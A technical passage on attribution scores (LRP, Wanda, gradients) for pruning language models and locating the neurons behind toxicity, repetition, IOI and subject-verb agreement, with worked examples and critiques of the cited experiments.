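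Signed contrasts can give a neuron that plays no part in the toxicity the same value as one that does. A neuron that scores −1 on general texts and 0 on toxic texts has a contrast of −1, and so does a neuron that scores 0 on general texts and 1 on toxic texts. Eswar and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the part of the score that promotes the behaviour. They discard the other part on each prompt before averaging, so opposite effects on different prompts can't cancel either.

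Training pushes the average gradient of the prediction error towards zero, so on ordinary text the signed gradients of many tokens nearly cancel. The pruning method *F-WANDA* avoids this by squaring each gradient before averaging. Averaging before squaring made the method remove nearly the same share of weights from every row, and accuracy on MMLU fell to 41.6 per cent, no better than Wanda's. Squaring is therefore useful for judging whether a component matters at all.

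### How many texts, and at what cost

LRP requires more texts than Wanda. In Hatefi and colleagues' compression test on TinyLlama, going from 128 samples to 8,192 lowered LRP's perplexity from 11.85 to 11.35, below Wanda's 11.52 with 128. (These figures are from the paper's first version. A later one has the title *Attribution-guided pruning for insight and control*.)

LRP's lead with 8,192 samples comes from an unequal comparison, because the researchers ran Wanda on at most 1,024 samples before its official code ran out of graphics memory. That limit comes from the code, since the norm in Wanda's formula can be accumulated in batches. More texts would probably have made little difference, though. On Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.9998 between Wanda's row scores from 8 texts and from 128. The correlation was 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP.

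Small changes in the scores can greatly change which rows are removed. Eswar and colleagues used the Jaccard index, the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either, to compare sets of the lowest-ranked 10 per cent of rows. For LRP, the index between the rows chosen from 8 texts and from 128 was 0.51, and with 64 texts it rose only to 0.81. For Wanda it was never below 0.98. A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. Ranking by magnitude is perfectly stable because it uses no texts, and the rows that seemed safe to remove by their Wanda scores were often vital.

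More texts do not always improve the result. When the researchers used LRP scores to zero the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of rows in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity fell from 1,092 with 8 texts to 830 with 128. When they zeroed 10 per cent, it rose from 143 to 219. Their texts had at most 128 tokens each, compared with 2,048 for Hatefi and colleagues, whose 128 samples therefore contained at least 16 times as much text. Yang and colleagues' gradient-based extension of Wanda also did better with larger sets, but even with 16 samples of 16 tokens it gave a lower perplexity than ordinary Wanda. F-WANDA's accuracy on MMLU rose only from 42.5 per cent with 32 samples to 43.3 per cent with 512.

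Hatefi and colleagues give these approximate costs for one sample of 2,048 tokens on TinyLlama:

| Score | Time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 5 seconds | 60 GB |
| Wanda | 1 second | 5 GB |

LRP takes longer because it adds a backward pass, and it has to keep activations and relevances in memory. The 60 GB is more than the 40 GB on each graphics card the researchers list, so either they spread the work over several cards or one of the figures is wrong. At 5 seconds each, 128 samples take about 11 minutes and 8,192 take more than 11 hours. On TinyLlama, using the larger sample lowered perplexity by 0.5. Eswar and colleagues' version of integrated gradients requires 16 backward passes per text, while LRP requires one.

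Hatefi and colleagues conclude that LRP is the better choice when reference data is plentiful, yet they removed behaviours using sets of only 93 and 53 prompts. Such small sets can work probably because compression and behaviour removal use different parts of the ranking. Compressing a model by half requires ranking many weights whose scores are close to zero, where a little noise changes the order. Finding the 100 neurons with the strongest contrast requires only that they stand out from the rest.

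*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives two reasons why a located circuit may change. The researcher may have drawn a different sample of texts, and a larger sample reduces this effect. The researcher may also have chosen a different kind of contrast input or different settings, and adding texts does not remove the dependence on those choices. Eswar and colleagues measured the effect of replacing Wikipedia texts with C4. For integrated gradients, the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of rows under the two sets of texts had a Jaccard index of 0.77, and perplexity after removing the rows rose from 98 to 206. Some of that rise is probably because the test used Wikipedia text. For LRP, the rows changed more, with an index of 0.65, but perplexity fell from 830 to 732.

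### Making the cut and checking it

The procedure scores the model once and then removes all *q* components together, although each removal can change the importance of those that remain. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) examined this for whole transformer blocks, scoring each block by its effect on accuracy. After some blocks were removed, others that had seemed harmful became neutral or useful, and rescoring after each removal led to a different pruned model. The scores shifted sharply on a set of mathematics problems but only slightly, at least at first, on a set of programming tasks.

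Removing a hundred neurons removes much less of the model than removing a whole block, so one round of scoring may be enough. If the behaviour survives, rescoring the edited model is a sensible next step, because a backup component that contributed little before may now be producing the behaviour.

Researchers choose *q* by trying several values. Hatefi and colleagues report that very small cuts barely changed the behaviour and large ones damaged the model. The prompts for the final test should differ from those used for scoring and choosing *q*, or the edit may look better than it is.

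Measuring the behaviour alone is not enough, because a broken model can score well. A model that produced random tokens would hardly ever repeat itself, so its uniqueness ratio would be close to 1. Toxicity ratings can mislead in the other direction. *Dissecting Language Models* reports that after many MLP neurons were removed from a Llama 2 model, none of its replies crossed the toxicity threshold, but the average toxicity rating rose because the text had become garbled. The paper did not find this effect when attention neurons were pruned. Perplexity on ordinary text catches much of this damage, but it measures how well the model predicts someone else's text, so reading some of the model's own replies also helps.

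### An example with three weights

A network with three weights shows what the contrast contributes and what the scores contribute. Let

- x₁ = 0.5·a₁ + 5·a₃
- x₂ = 2·a₂
- y = x₁ / √((x₁² + x₂²)/2)

The weights are w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 5, and the last line is a normalisation layer like those in a transformer. On the behaviour text the inputs (a₁, a₂, a₃) are (6, 2, 0), so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4 and y = 0.849. On the general text they are (0, 2, 1), so x₁ = 5, x₂ = 4 and y = 1.104. The aim is to lower y on the behaviour text and leave it unchanged on the general text. Cutting w₁ achieves this, because y falls to 0 on the behaviour text and stays the same on the general text, where a₁ = 0.

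The table gives each weight's score on the behaviour text, then its contrast, which is its score on general text minus its score on the behaviour text. The true effect is how much removing the weight lowers *y*.

| Score | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₁, contrast | w₂, contrast | w₃, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0 | −0.849 | 0.256 | 1.104 |
| LRP | 0.849 | 0 | 0 | −0.849 | 0 | 1.104 |
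| Gradient times weight | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 | −0.543 | 0.112 | 0.431 |
| Wanda | 3 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LRP gives the exact effect of w₁ but gives no effect for w₂, because w₂ lowers *y* only by making the divisor larger and LRP treats the divisor as a constant. The gradient score is close to the true effect for w₂ but about a third too low for w₁, because the slope at x₁ = 3 is flatter than the average slope between 0 and 3.

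Neither error changes which weight to cut. After the subtraction, LRP, the gradient and Wanda all give w₁ the lowest score. Magnitude gives three zeros, so it provides no basis for choosing. Cutting the largest weight, w₃, instead would leave the behaviour at 0.849 and reduce the general output from 1.104 to 0.

Wanda succeeds here only because of the contrast. On the behaviour text alone, it ranks w₂ highest, and removing w₂ would strengthen the behaviour, raising *y* from 0.849 to 1.414. LRP and the gradient pick w₁ even without the contrast, but only because no other weight raises *y* on the behaviour text.

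Real models have many components that help with almost any text. Suppose the example has one too, a fourth weight that contributes 4 to x₁ on both texts. On the behaviour text alone, LRP, the gradient and the true effect (0.379 against 0.228) now all rank this weight above w₁. But removing it would lower the general output from 1.292 to 1.104. Someone who looked only at the behaviour text would therefore remove the wrong weight, even with perfect measurements of each weight's effect. With the contrast, the true effect and all three scores that use the texts again rank w₁ first.

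Contrasting scores thus accounts for much of the success in locating components, and it can improve any score that depends on the texts. But it can't show whether a weight raises or lowers the output if the score itself doesn't. If w₁ in the three-weight network were −0.5 instead of 0.5, it would lower *y* to −0.849 on the behaviour text, and removing it would raise *y* to 0. Wanda's contrast for w₁ would still be −3, so Wanda would still cut that weight first. LRP's contrast would change to 0.849 and the gradient's to 0.543, so neither method would choose it for removal.

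## Removing toxic and repetitive output from a small model

Hatefi and colleagues applied the contrastive procedure to the smallest OPT model to stop it from producing toxic or repetitive text. They used LRP, gradient and Wanda scores to choose which parts of its MLPs to remove, and LRP gave the best results for both behaviours. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from finding the right components, because the researchers tested the edited model on the same prompts they had used for scoring, which they had chosen because the model replied badly to them.

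### The toxicity experiment

The 93 prompts with highly toxic replies were used to choose 100 neurons to remove from the fc1 layers, about 0.3 per cent of the total. Removing the neurons chosen by LRP markedly lowered the average toxicity of the replies and barely changed perplexity. Gradient and Wanda scores achieved only part of this improvement. Even with LRP, the effect varied from prompt to prompt.

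LRP also did best when the researchers removed rows of fc2 or small numbers of individual weights. Hatefi and colleagues call a row of either layer a neuron, but only the rows of fc1 are neurons in the usual sense. A row of fc2 combines the outputs of all 3,072 of the MLP's neurons to compute what the MLP adds to one entry of the residual stream. The researchers note that the type of layer strongly affects the outcome. They show effect sizes only in plots, so their results are more useful for ranking the scores than for stating how much toxicity an edit removes.

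### The repetition experiment

The researchers measured repetition by the response uniqueness ratio, which is the number of different tokens in a reply divided by its length in tokens. They used the 53 prompts on which the model repeated itself. For instance, the model continues "Love is something that" with "is shared by all" and then starts the same sentence again. Their example code uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so makes loops more likely.

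Removing 20 neurons chosen by LRP made the replies clearly more varied without harming perplexity. Removing neurons chosen by gradient scores had a moderate effect, and removing those chosen by Wanda had little. The paper's preferred cut removes even fewer weights, about 7,000 individual fc1 weights (roughly 0.03 per cent of the weights in those layers), whereas 20 fc1 neurons have 15,360 incoming weights in total. The average ratio rose, but as with toxicity, the effect differed between prompts.

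### Why Wanda and the gradient did worse

Wanda's weak results are unsurprising, since its contrast does not reflect whether an fc1 neuron becomes active, and ranking weights within rows spread the pruning across every neuron. The difference in each neuron's activation between the two sets of texts would have been a fairer baseline. Hatefi and colleagues included activation as a baseline in their IOI experiment, but here they compared only LRP, gradient and Wanda.

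The gradient's result is harder to interpret because the paper's first version does not define the gradient score. It may be the raw gradient, which does not account for how active a neuron is. For example, a neuron with a slope of 2 and an activation of 0.1 contributes about 0.2 to the output, and one with a slope of 1 and an activation of 3 contributes about 3, but the raw gradient ranks the first higher. If so, LRP could have done better than the gradient only because it includes the activation.

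If the baseline was instead the gradient multiplied by the weight or activation, LRP's advantage would be evidence that its special rules for normalisation and attention help, because those rules are the main difference between the two methods on OPT. Hatefi and colleagues attribute the advantage to noise in the gradients, but the two calculations share so much on OPT that much of the noise should affect both.

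### Other explanations for the improvement

Prompts picked for extreme scores usually score less extremely the next time. Suppose a model's replies to a prompt have a toxicity of 0.95 half the time and 0.2 the other half. If someone keeps the prompt after seeing a 0.95, the expected score on the next run is 0.575, even if nobody has edited the model.

The researchers chose the prompts that had drawn the model's most toxic replies, so a different reply will usually be milder, whichever neurons they removed. An edit can produce a quite different reply by changing just one early word. The toxicity scale also stops at 1, so a reply rated 0.9 can get worse by only 0.1 but improve by as much as 0.9. Running the unedited model again would not reveal this problem, because with greedy decoding it always gives the same reply.

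High toxicity depends only partly on the prompt. RealToxicityPrompts has a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that draw extremely toxic text from language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave these prompts to GPT-2 medium, and the replies had an average Perspective rating of only 0.453. Switching to another model is a much bigger change than removing 100 neurons, so this result doesn't show how far OPT's ratings would have fallen anyway.

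This effect could help explain LRP's lead even though all three scores were tested on the same prompts, because the edits may have changed different numbers of replies. If LRP picks neurons that affect the output more, removing them will change more replies, and more of the ratings will move back towards the average. Perplexity stayed steady, so the edit had little effect on encyclopedia text, but it does not measure how many of the 93 replies changed for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

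The choice of neurons may also overfit the prompts, since the procedure picks 100 of 36,864 neurons using only 93 prompts. The per-prompt results in the paper's first version are for the same prompts that the researchers used for scoring, and the text doesn't mention held-out prompts or a comparison with random neurons. It describes only one set of prompts for each behaviour, whereas the researchers repeated the compression test with three sets of texts and the IOI test with six.

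A better test would score the neurons on half of the prompts and measure the result on the other half, sampling several replies to each prompt before and after the edit. Removing 100 random neurons from the same layers would show how much of the improvement could come from any edit of that size.

### Fewer repeated words and better text

A higher uniqueness ratio does not always mean a better reply. The paper lists 56 repetition prompts, although the list's title gives the number as 53. Seventeen are a single word said three times, such as "Okay, okay, okay", and another eight explicitly ask for repetition, such as "Repeat this forever:". An edit that stops the model from repeating itself in response to those eight makes it worse at following instructions. Repetition is plainly a fault only after ordinary openings, such as "Once upon a time".

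The ratio also depends on the length of the reply. A loop of ten different tokens has a ratio of 0.5 after 20 tokens and 0.2 after 50, so an edit could raise the ratio just by making the model stop sooner. The ratio also falls with length in good prose, though less sharply, because good prose reuses commas and words like "the". Token order doesn't affect the ratio, so shuffling a sensible reply into nonsense leaves it unchanged.

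*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruning by itself makes language models repeat themselves more. General damage from removing weights should therefore have lowered the uniqueness ratio, but in OPT the ratio rose. This supports the repetition result but is not decisive, because any small edit might stop a particular repetitive loop.

### Repetition neurons in larger models

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) avoids several of these problems in a study of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion weights. Hiraoka and Inui started each text with ten random tokens and let the model continue. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, which excludes the ordinary reuse of common words. They collected 1,000 such texts from each model.

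A neuron's score is its average activation over the 30 tokens after the repetition starts, minus its average over the 30 tokens before. Both stretches come from the same text, so differences in topic and style largely cancel, which makes this a cleaner contrast than the one between short prompts and web pages. Computing the score needs no backward pass. Few neurons had very high scores. Of the top 0.5 per cent, the largest group was in the last layer, with a second concentration in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that neurons in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern and those in the last layer make the model copy it, though they inferred these roles mostly from where the neurons are.

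For the test, they generated another 100 repetitive texts with each model and set the neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Zeroing random neurons was less effective. In one example, Gemma-2B lists the features of a house as questions and then keeps repeating "The driveway?". With its top 600 repetition neurons zeroed, about 0.2 per cent of the total, it writes ordinary sentences about the house instead.

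Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the repetition. That estimate may be too high, because any edit might have stopped some of the loops, and 35 per cent was the best result among several settings. It may also be too low if other components compensated for the missing neurons. Most of the repetitive texts remained repetitive, and Hiraoka and Inui leave open what causes the rest of the repetition.

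The edit also raised perplexity moderately in the three English-language models, and by more than zeroing random neurons did. In the Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B, perplexity rose substantially even when Hiraoka and Inui zeroed fewer neurons. The test text was English, and they suspect that neurons involved in Japanese repetition have other functions in English.

They also tried to cause repetition by adding 1 to the activations of the same neurons in texts that had not been repetitive. This produced more loops than boosting random neurons, though that also produced many. Boosting 500 neurons in Gemma-2B or 800 in LLaMA-3.2-3B raised perplexity above 100, so the models were badly impaired. How the loops began is more informative, because in a typical case the model finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying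 in particular.

Another group, working on machine translation, had independently used a gradient-based score to find repetition neurons in LLaMA-7B. Hiraoka and Inui consider the two groups' results similar and recommend their own score because it is simpler. Nobody compared the two scores on the same model and texts, but the similar results make it doubtful that finding repetition neurons requires tracing the output back through the model.

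Comparing activations can still go wrong if one ignores the direction of the difference. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a baseline that correlates each activation with how varied the protein sequence is, ranks the activations by the absolute value of the correlation, and zeroes the highest-ranked ones. This can remove activations that accompany varied sequences, which might increase repetition.

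### Toxicity neurons

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, looked for toxicity neurons in models with up to 40 billion weights. They treated every MLP neuron as a detector of toxic text and recorded its highest activation in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. They scored each neuron by its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the neuron separates the two groups perfectly.

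They then tried three kinds of edit. One sets the best detectors to zero, and another multiplies their activations by a constant factor, such as a half. The third, called AURA, multiplies each neuron's activation by

1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5)

if its AUROC is above 0.5, and leaves the other neurons alone. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20 per cent of its activation, while one at 0.55 keeps 90 per cent. The change can be built permanently into the weights.

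The toxicity test used 5,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 replies to each. The prompts were not chosen based on the tested model's replies, and the comments used for scoring came from a different dataset, so the improvements cannot come from selecting extreme replies. The test used a public toxicity classifier instead of Perspective, which is not public and may be discontinued. The table compares zeroing and AURA by toxicity score and by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

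| Model | Toxicity, intact | Toxicity, zeroed | Toxicity, AURA | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, zeroed | Perplexity, AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
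| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

Suau and colleagues argue that damping neurons works better than zeroing them, and their damping method, AURA, clearly reduces toxicity more in five of the seven models. On Llama-2 and Mistral, however, zeroing reduces toxicity more, with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing also lowered Llama-2's accuracy on common-sense questions from 0.531 to 0.489, while AURA lowered it only to 0.529. Mistral's accuracy hardly changed, at 0.569 with zeroing and 0.572 for both AURA and the intact model.

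In MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the activations instead still reduced toxicity when about 4,000 neurons were edited. Damping random neurons worsened perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. This is good evidence that the selected neurons help to produce toxic text, even though the score measures only how they respond to it.

AURA probably damps a large share of MLP neurons slightly, because a neuron unrelated to toxicity has roughly an even chance of an AUROC just above 0.5. AURA's success therefore does not show that toxicity depends on only a few neurons.

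To find toxicity neurons in GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's residual stream, with 94 per cent accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weights. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the vocabulary's token vectors shows which tokens the neuron promotes, and the top neurons promoted mostly swear words, sexual terms and insults.

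As a test, they subtracted a multiple of one neuron's outgoing weights from the residual stream in the last layer. For neuron 770 of layer 19, this lowered the toxicity of the replies from 0.453 to 0.305 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3. The subtraction is the same size whether or not the neuron is active, so it also counteracts other parts of the model that promote the same words. We therefore can't infer from this result what removing the neuron would do.

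Lee and colleagues then trained the model to prefer non-toxic text, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights of the toxicity neurons barely changed. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that these neurons became less active. To undo the training, the researchers multiplied the incoming weights of seven toxicity neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458 without any increase in perplexity.

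Changing only seven of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons was enough, but a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation. The table of results also doesn't include a comparison with seven other neurons scaled the same way, and the experiment doesn't show that the original toxicity came mainly from those seven. It does show that training can suppress a behaviour by changing different parts of the model from those that produce it. Comparing the weights before and after training would have shown almost no difference in the toxicity neurons. Pruning can remove parts that preference training leaves in place, and Lee and colleagues ask whether removing the toxic regions would be more robust than bypassing them.

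More recently, *Head Pursuit* (2025) reported that reversing the contributions of a few attention heads in Mistral reduced toxicity, measured partly by counting toxic words that the researchers had not used to choose the heads. Intervening on random heads tended to leave toxicity unchanged or increase it. Hatefi et al. and Suau et al. could not have found these heads because they edited only MLP layers in their toxicity experiments.

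*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* scores individual weights by a signed version of gradient times weight and never removes weights that suppress harmful output. According to the paper, the full mechanism behind a harmful response includes general language-processing parts that many other tasks need. Such methods therefore remove at most the part of the mechanism specific to the behaviour.

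### How much the located parts account for

In the studies with random controls, editing a small, well-chosen set of components changed toxicity or repetition more than editing random ones. The results differ on whether such a set accounts for most of the behaviour. Zeroing toxicity neurons reduced the toxicity score by 73 per cent in Mistral-7B but by less than 2 per cent in Falcon-40B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the reduction in Falcon-7B was only 9 per cent. In the repetition study, most loops remained after editing.

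The smallest useful set may also be larger than a score suggests. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) finds that in models trained to reason step by step, researchers cannot narrow the causally important parts to fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel. Reasoning draws on much more of a model than swearing does, so the same limit may not hold for toxicity or repetition. But the finding is a reason to repeat the OPT experiment with 20 neurons on new prompts.

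The same work found that pruning based on the importance of the final answer token destroyed reasoning accuracy while barely changing perplexity. OPT's steady perplexity after the edits is therefore weak evidence that the model lost nothing else. Mistral and Falcon also differed, so a cut that works in a model with 125 million weights may not work in another, even one of similar size.

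## What sparse scores and small circuits show

Hatefi and colleagues give two further reasons to prefer LRP to Wanda for finding the parts behind a behaviour. LRP found smaller circuits for the IOI task in the small OPT model, and it gave high scores to fewer weights in TinyLlama. They call both results sparsity, but only the first comes from removing components and checking what the model can still do.

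### The IOI curves

For the IOI test, the researchers generated six sets of 128 sentences, each with a different random seed, and scored the model's components by LRP, Wanda, gradients and activation size. They then removed components, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured accuracy on the task at a range of pruning rates. They wanted to find out how little of the model can still do the task, whereas in the toxicity experiment they had removed the few components most specific to the behaviour. They did not subtract scores on general texts, so the remaining circuit includes whatever the model needs to process such sentences at all.

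Plotting accuracy against pruning rate gives a curve for each score. With a good score, the necessary components are pruned last, so the curve stays high for a long way and then falls steeply. To measure the size of a circuit, one chooses a minimum accuracy and finds the highest pruning rate at which the curve still reaches it. If accuracy is still acceptable with 80 per cent of the components pruned, the remaining 20 per cent are a circuit by that standard. Two curves can cross, so which score finds the smaller circuit can depend on the minimum chosen.

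A steep drop means that the components removed at that point mattered, given what was already gone, but those removed earlier may have mattered too. If either of two components can do a job, removing one leaves accuracy unchanged, and then removing the other makes it collapse. Hatefi and colleagues therefore read a flat stretch as a sign of redundancy. A curve can also rise, because some components work against the right answer. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes such heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2, called negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely.

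If accuracy means giving the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, a broken model that chooses at random would still score 50 per cent. Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between the two logits. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is 3.56 higher on average, and a circuit that kept a difference of only 0.5 on every sentence would have perfect accuracy after losing 86 per cent of the original difference.

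When the researchers pruned single weights in OPT's MLP layers, LRP preserved accuracy up to the highest pruning rates. Wanda was close behind, and gradients and activation size did worse. LRP also did best when they pruned whole neurons, though the resulting circuits were generally less sparse than those made of single weights. The paper again shows these results only in plots.

Wanda did well even though its score contains no information about which name is correct. Keeping the weights that carry the most activity on IOI sentences is apparently almost enough to keep the skill. Wanda's circuits must look very different from LRP's, even with the same number of weights, because Wanda ranked weights within each row and LRP ranked them across layers. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, every neuron in fc1 still has a tenth of its incoming weights under Wanda, whereas LRP could remove whole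 neurons.

Such a curve can fall early if the gradient ranks important components too low. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* describes this in transformers trained on a reversal task. Removing a group of components that the gradient ranked as less critical lowered accuracy by 36.4 per cent on average, while removing a group it ranked as more critical lowered accuracy by 10.1 per cent. Pruning from the lowest gradient score up would therefore have removed the more important group first. The damage varied a lot between training runs, and the models were far simpler than OPT, so this is only a possible explanation of the OPT result.

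### The attention heads

None of the scores that Hatefi and colleagues tried on OPT's attention heads worked well. They conclude that all the heads work together on IOI and all are needed. That would be surprising, because this OPT model has 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found that 26 were enough.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, whereas the pruning experiment set the outputs of pruned heads to zero. Zeroing many heads could ruin performance on the task even if few of them carry information about the names. The scores may also have ranked the heads badly, for instance by underrating heads that steer other heads' attention.

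The learned masks in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* are consistent with this, since they removed more of the attention than of the MLP blocks for IOI in Llama models. In the late layers of Llama 3.2-1B, the surviving heads had roles like those in GPT-2, such as moving the right name to the output and suppressing the wrong one. The larger Llama model generally tolerated at least as much pruning as the smaller one. These results do not refute the claim about OPT, which is a different model. Repeating the OPT test with mean ablation or a learned mask would show whether the heads are indispensable or just poorly ranked.

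### Counting high scores

The second result is the count of high scores across TinyLlama's 154 linear layers. Hatefi and colleagues used 128 samples of web text, drawn with a single random seed, and rescaled the scores of each method by

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Fewer LRP scores than Wanda scores exceeded a given threshold. The researchers take this as evidence that LRP assigns importance to fewer components, and they cite both this and the IOI result in recommending LRP for finding circuits.

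This count depends heavily on the highest score. If ten components have scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, seven of them exceed 0.3 after rescaling. If the top score were 90 instead of 9, only one would exceed 0.3, because the second-highest rescaled score would drop from 0.89 to 0.09. The order would not change, so pruning half the components would still remove the same five. If 90 is the top component's true effect, the behaviour does depend mainly on that component, but the count would be the same if the 90 were an error.

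LRP scores may well have more extreme values than Wanda scores just because of how they are computed. A Wanda score is the product of two factors, while an LRP score for a weight has a third, which carries relevance back from the output. Suppose each factor is independently 1 or 10 with equal chance. A quarter of the two-factor products then reach their maximum of 100, and an eighth of the three-factor products reach their maximum of 1,000. Once each set is rescaled to a maximum of 1, only the products at the maximum exceed 0.5, so the third factor halves the number above 0.5 even if it is random noise.

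Noise is a possible explanation. Hatefi and colleagues compared the distributions of scores from 128 samples with those from single samples in three layers of TinyLlama. Wanda's distribution hardly changed, while LRP's varied more. A score that varies more between texts tends to produce more outliers when there are few texts, and a single outlier lowers every other rescaled score.

LRP's more concentrated scores also did not lead to better pruning in the compression test. With 128 samples, pruning by LRP gave TinyLlama slightly worse perplexity than pruning by Wanda. The number of high scores is therefore not evidence that a mechanism is concentrated in a few weights, or that the score has ranked the weights well. Testing either claim requires removing components and measuring the behaviour, as in the IOI test.

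### Neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues made such measurements in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". The benchmark has four kinds of sentence, from those with plain subjects ("The parents") to those with subjects followed by a clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). Each sentence has a partner whose subject has the other grammatical number. They scored components on 300 pairs of each kind and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others.

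They measured the behaviour by *m*, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. To test a circuit, they kept the highest-scoring components and replaced every other component of that type with its average activation. Write m(C) for the average of *m* when only the circuit works, m(rest) when only the components outside it work, m(M) for the whole model, and m(∅) when all the components in question are at their averages. Then

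faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the task as well as the whole model, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot do the task. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower number means a more complete circuit. Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 4.2, and it falls to 0.2 when every part is set to its average value. If the circuit alone achieves 4.0 and the rest of the model alone achieves 0.6, faithfulness is (4.0 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 0.95 and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 0.1.

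Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. Because faithfulness is computed from averages, errors in opposite directions can also cancel. For example, a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 even if it produces half the model's logit difference on half the sentences and one and a half times the model's difference on the other half.

Relevance patching, the variant of LRP that compares two prompts, produced a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is about 0.04% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients needed larger circuits to do as well.

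That figure counts a neuron separately at each token position. In one of the researchers' larger circuits, for sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. The circuit therefore has fewer distinct neurons than components. Pruning cannot produce such a circuit, because it removes a neuron from every position of every text, while the circuit keeps a neuron only at certain positions. The count also excludes the attention heads, which kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are sufficient only together with all of the model's attention.

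The high-scoring neurons make sense for the task. At the subject, many are in the middle layers and respond to grammatical number. Neuron 4140 of layer 17, for example, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are in late layers and are connected with the verb's form.

### Why circuit sizes are hard to compare

The choice of component can matter more than the choice of score. With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, even though the model has more than three times as many neurons as output entries. Arora and colleagues found that scores were more spread out among the activations. They argue that a few large scores can then add up to the same total effect as many small ones. The wider spread does coincide with smaller circuits here, but the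 result is convincing because of the ablation test.

The size of a circuit also depends on whether it is counted in neurons or connections. For the same behaviour in the same model that gave a circuit of 200 neurons, the researchers also removed connections between the thousand highest-scoring neurons. They needed to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent.

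Relevance patching was also tested on a public benchmark whose circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them. The benchmark averages the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is ideal. Over five tasks on Llama 3.1, relevance patching scored 0.08 on connections, the same as plain attribution patching, and integrated gradients scored 0.10 or 0.16 depending on the version. Relevance patching had a clear advantage over gradients for single neurons, but that advantage nearly vanished for these larger components. Attribution patching on whole components instead of connections scored 0.45, and a random choice scored 0.74.

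The type of ablation also matters. On the same benchmark, attribution patching scored 0.15 when it estimated the effect of replacing activations with averages and 0.08 when it estimated the effect of replacing them with values from a partner prompt, as the test does. Arora and colleagues repeated their subject-verb agreement experiment without partner prompts, setting ablated neurons to zero. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, and relevance patching still beat integrated gradients. In that study, the ranking of the methods was more robust than any single circuit size.

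Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, used a different kind of component for IOI, the features of a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separately trained network that stands in for a model's MLPs and splits their computation into many features, each of which can write to several later layers. For each prompt, they kept only a fixed number of features and compared the result with the original model using KL divergence and a version of faithfulness with the corrupted prompt as its baseline. KL divergence measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ, so lower is better. The table shows the results for 50 and 200 features.

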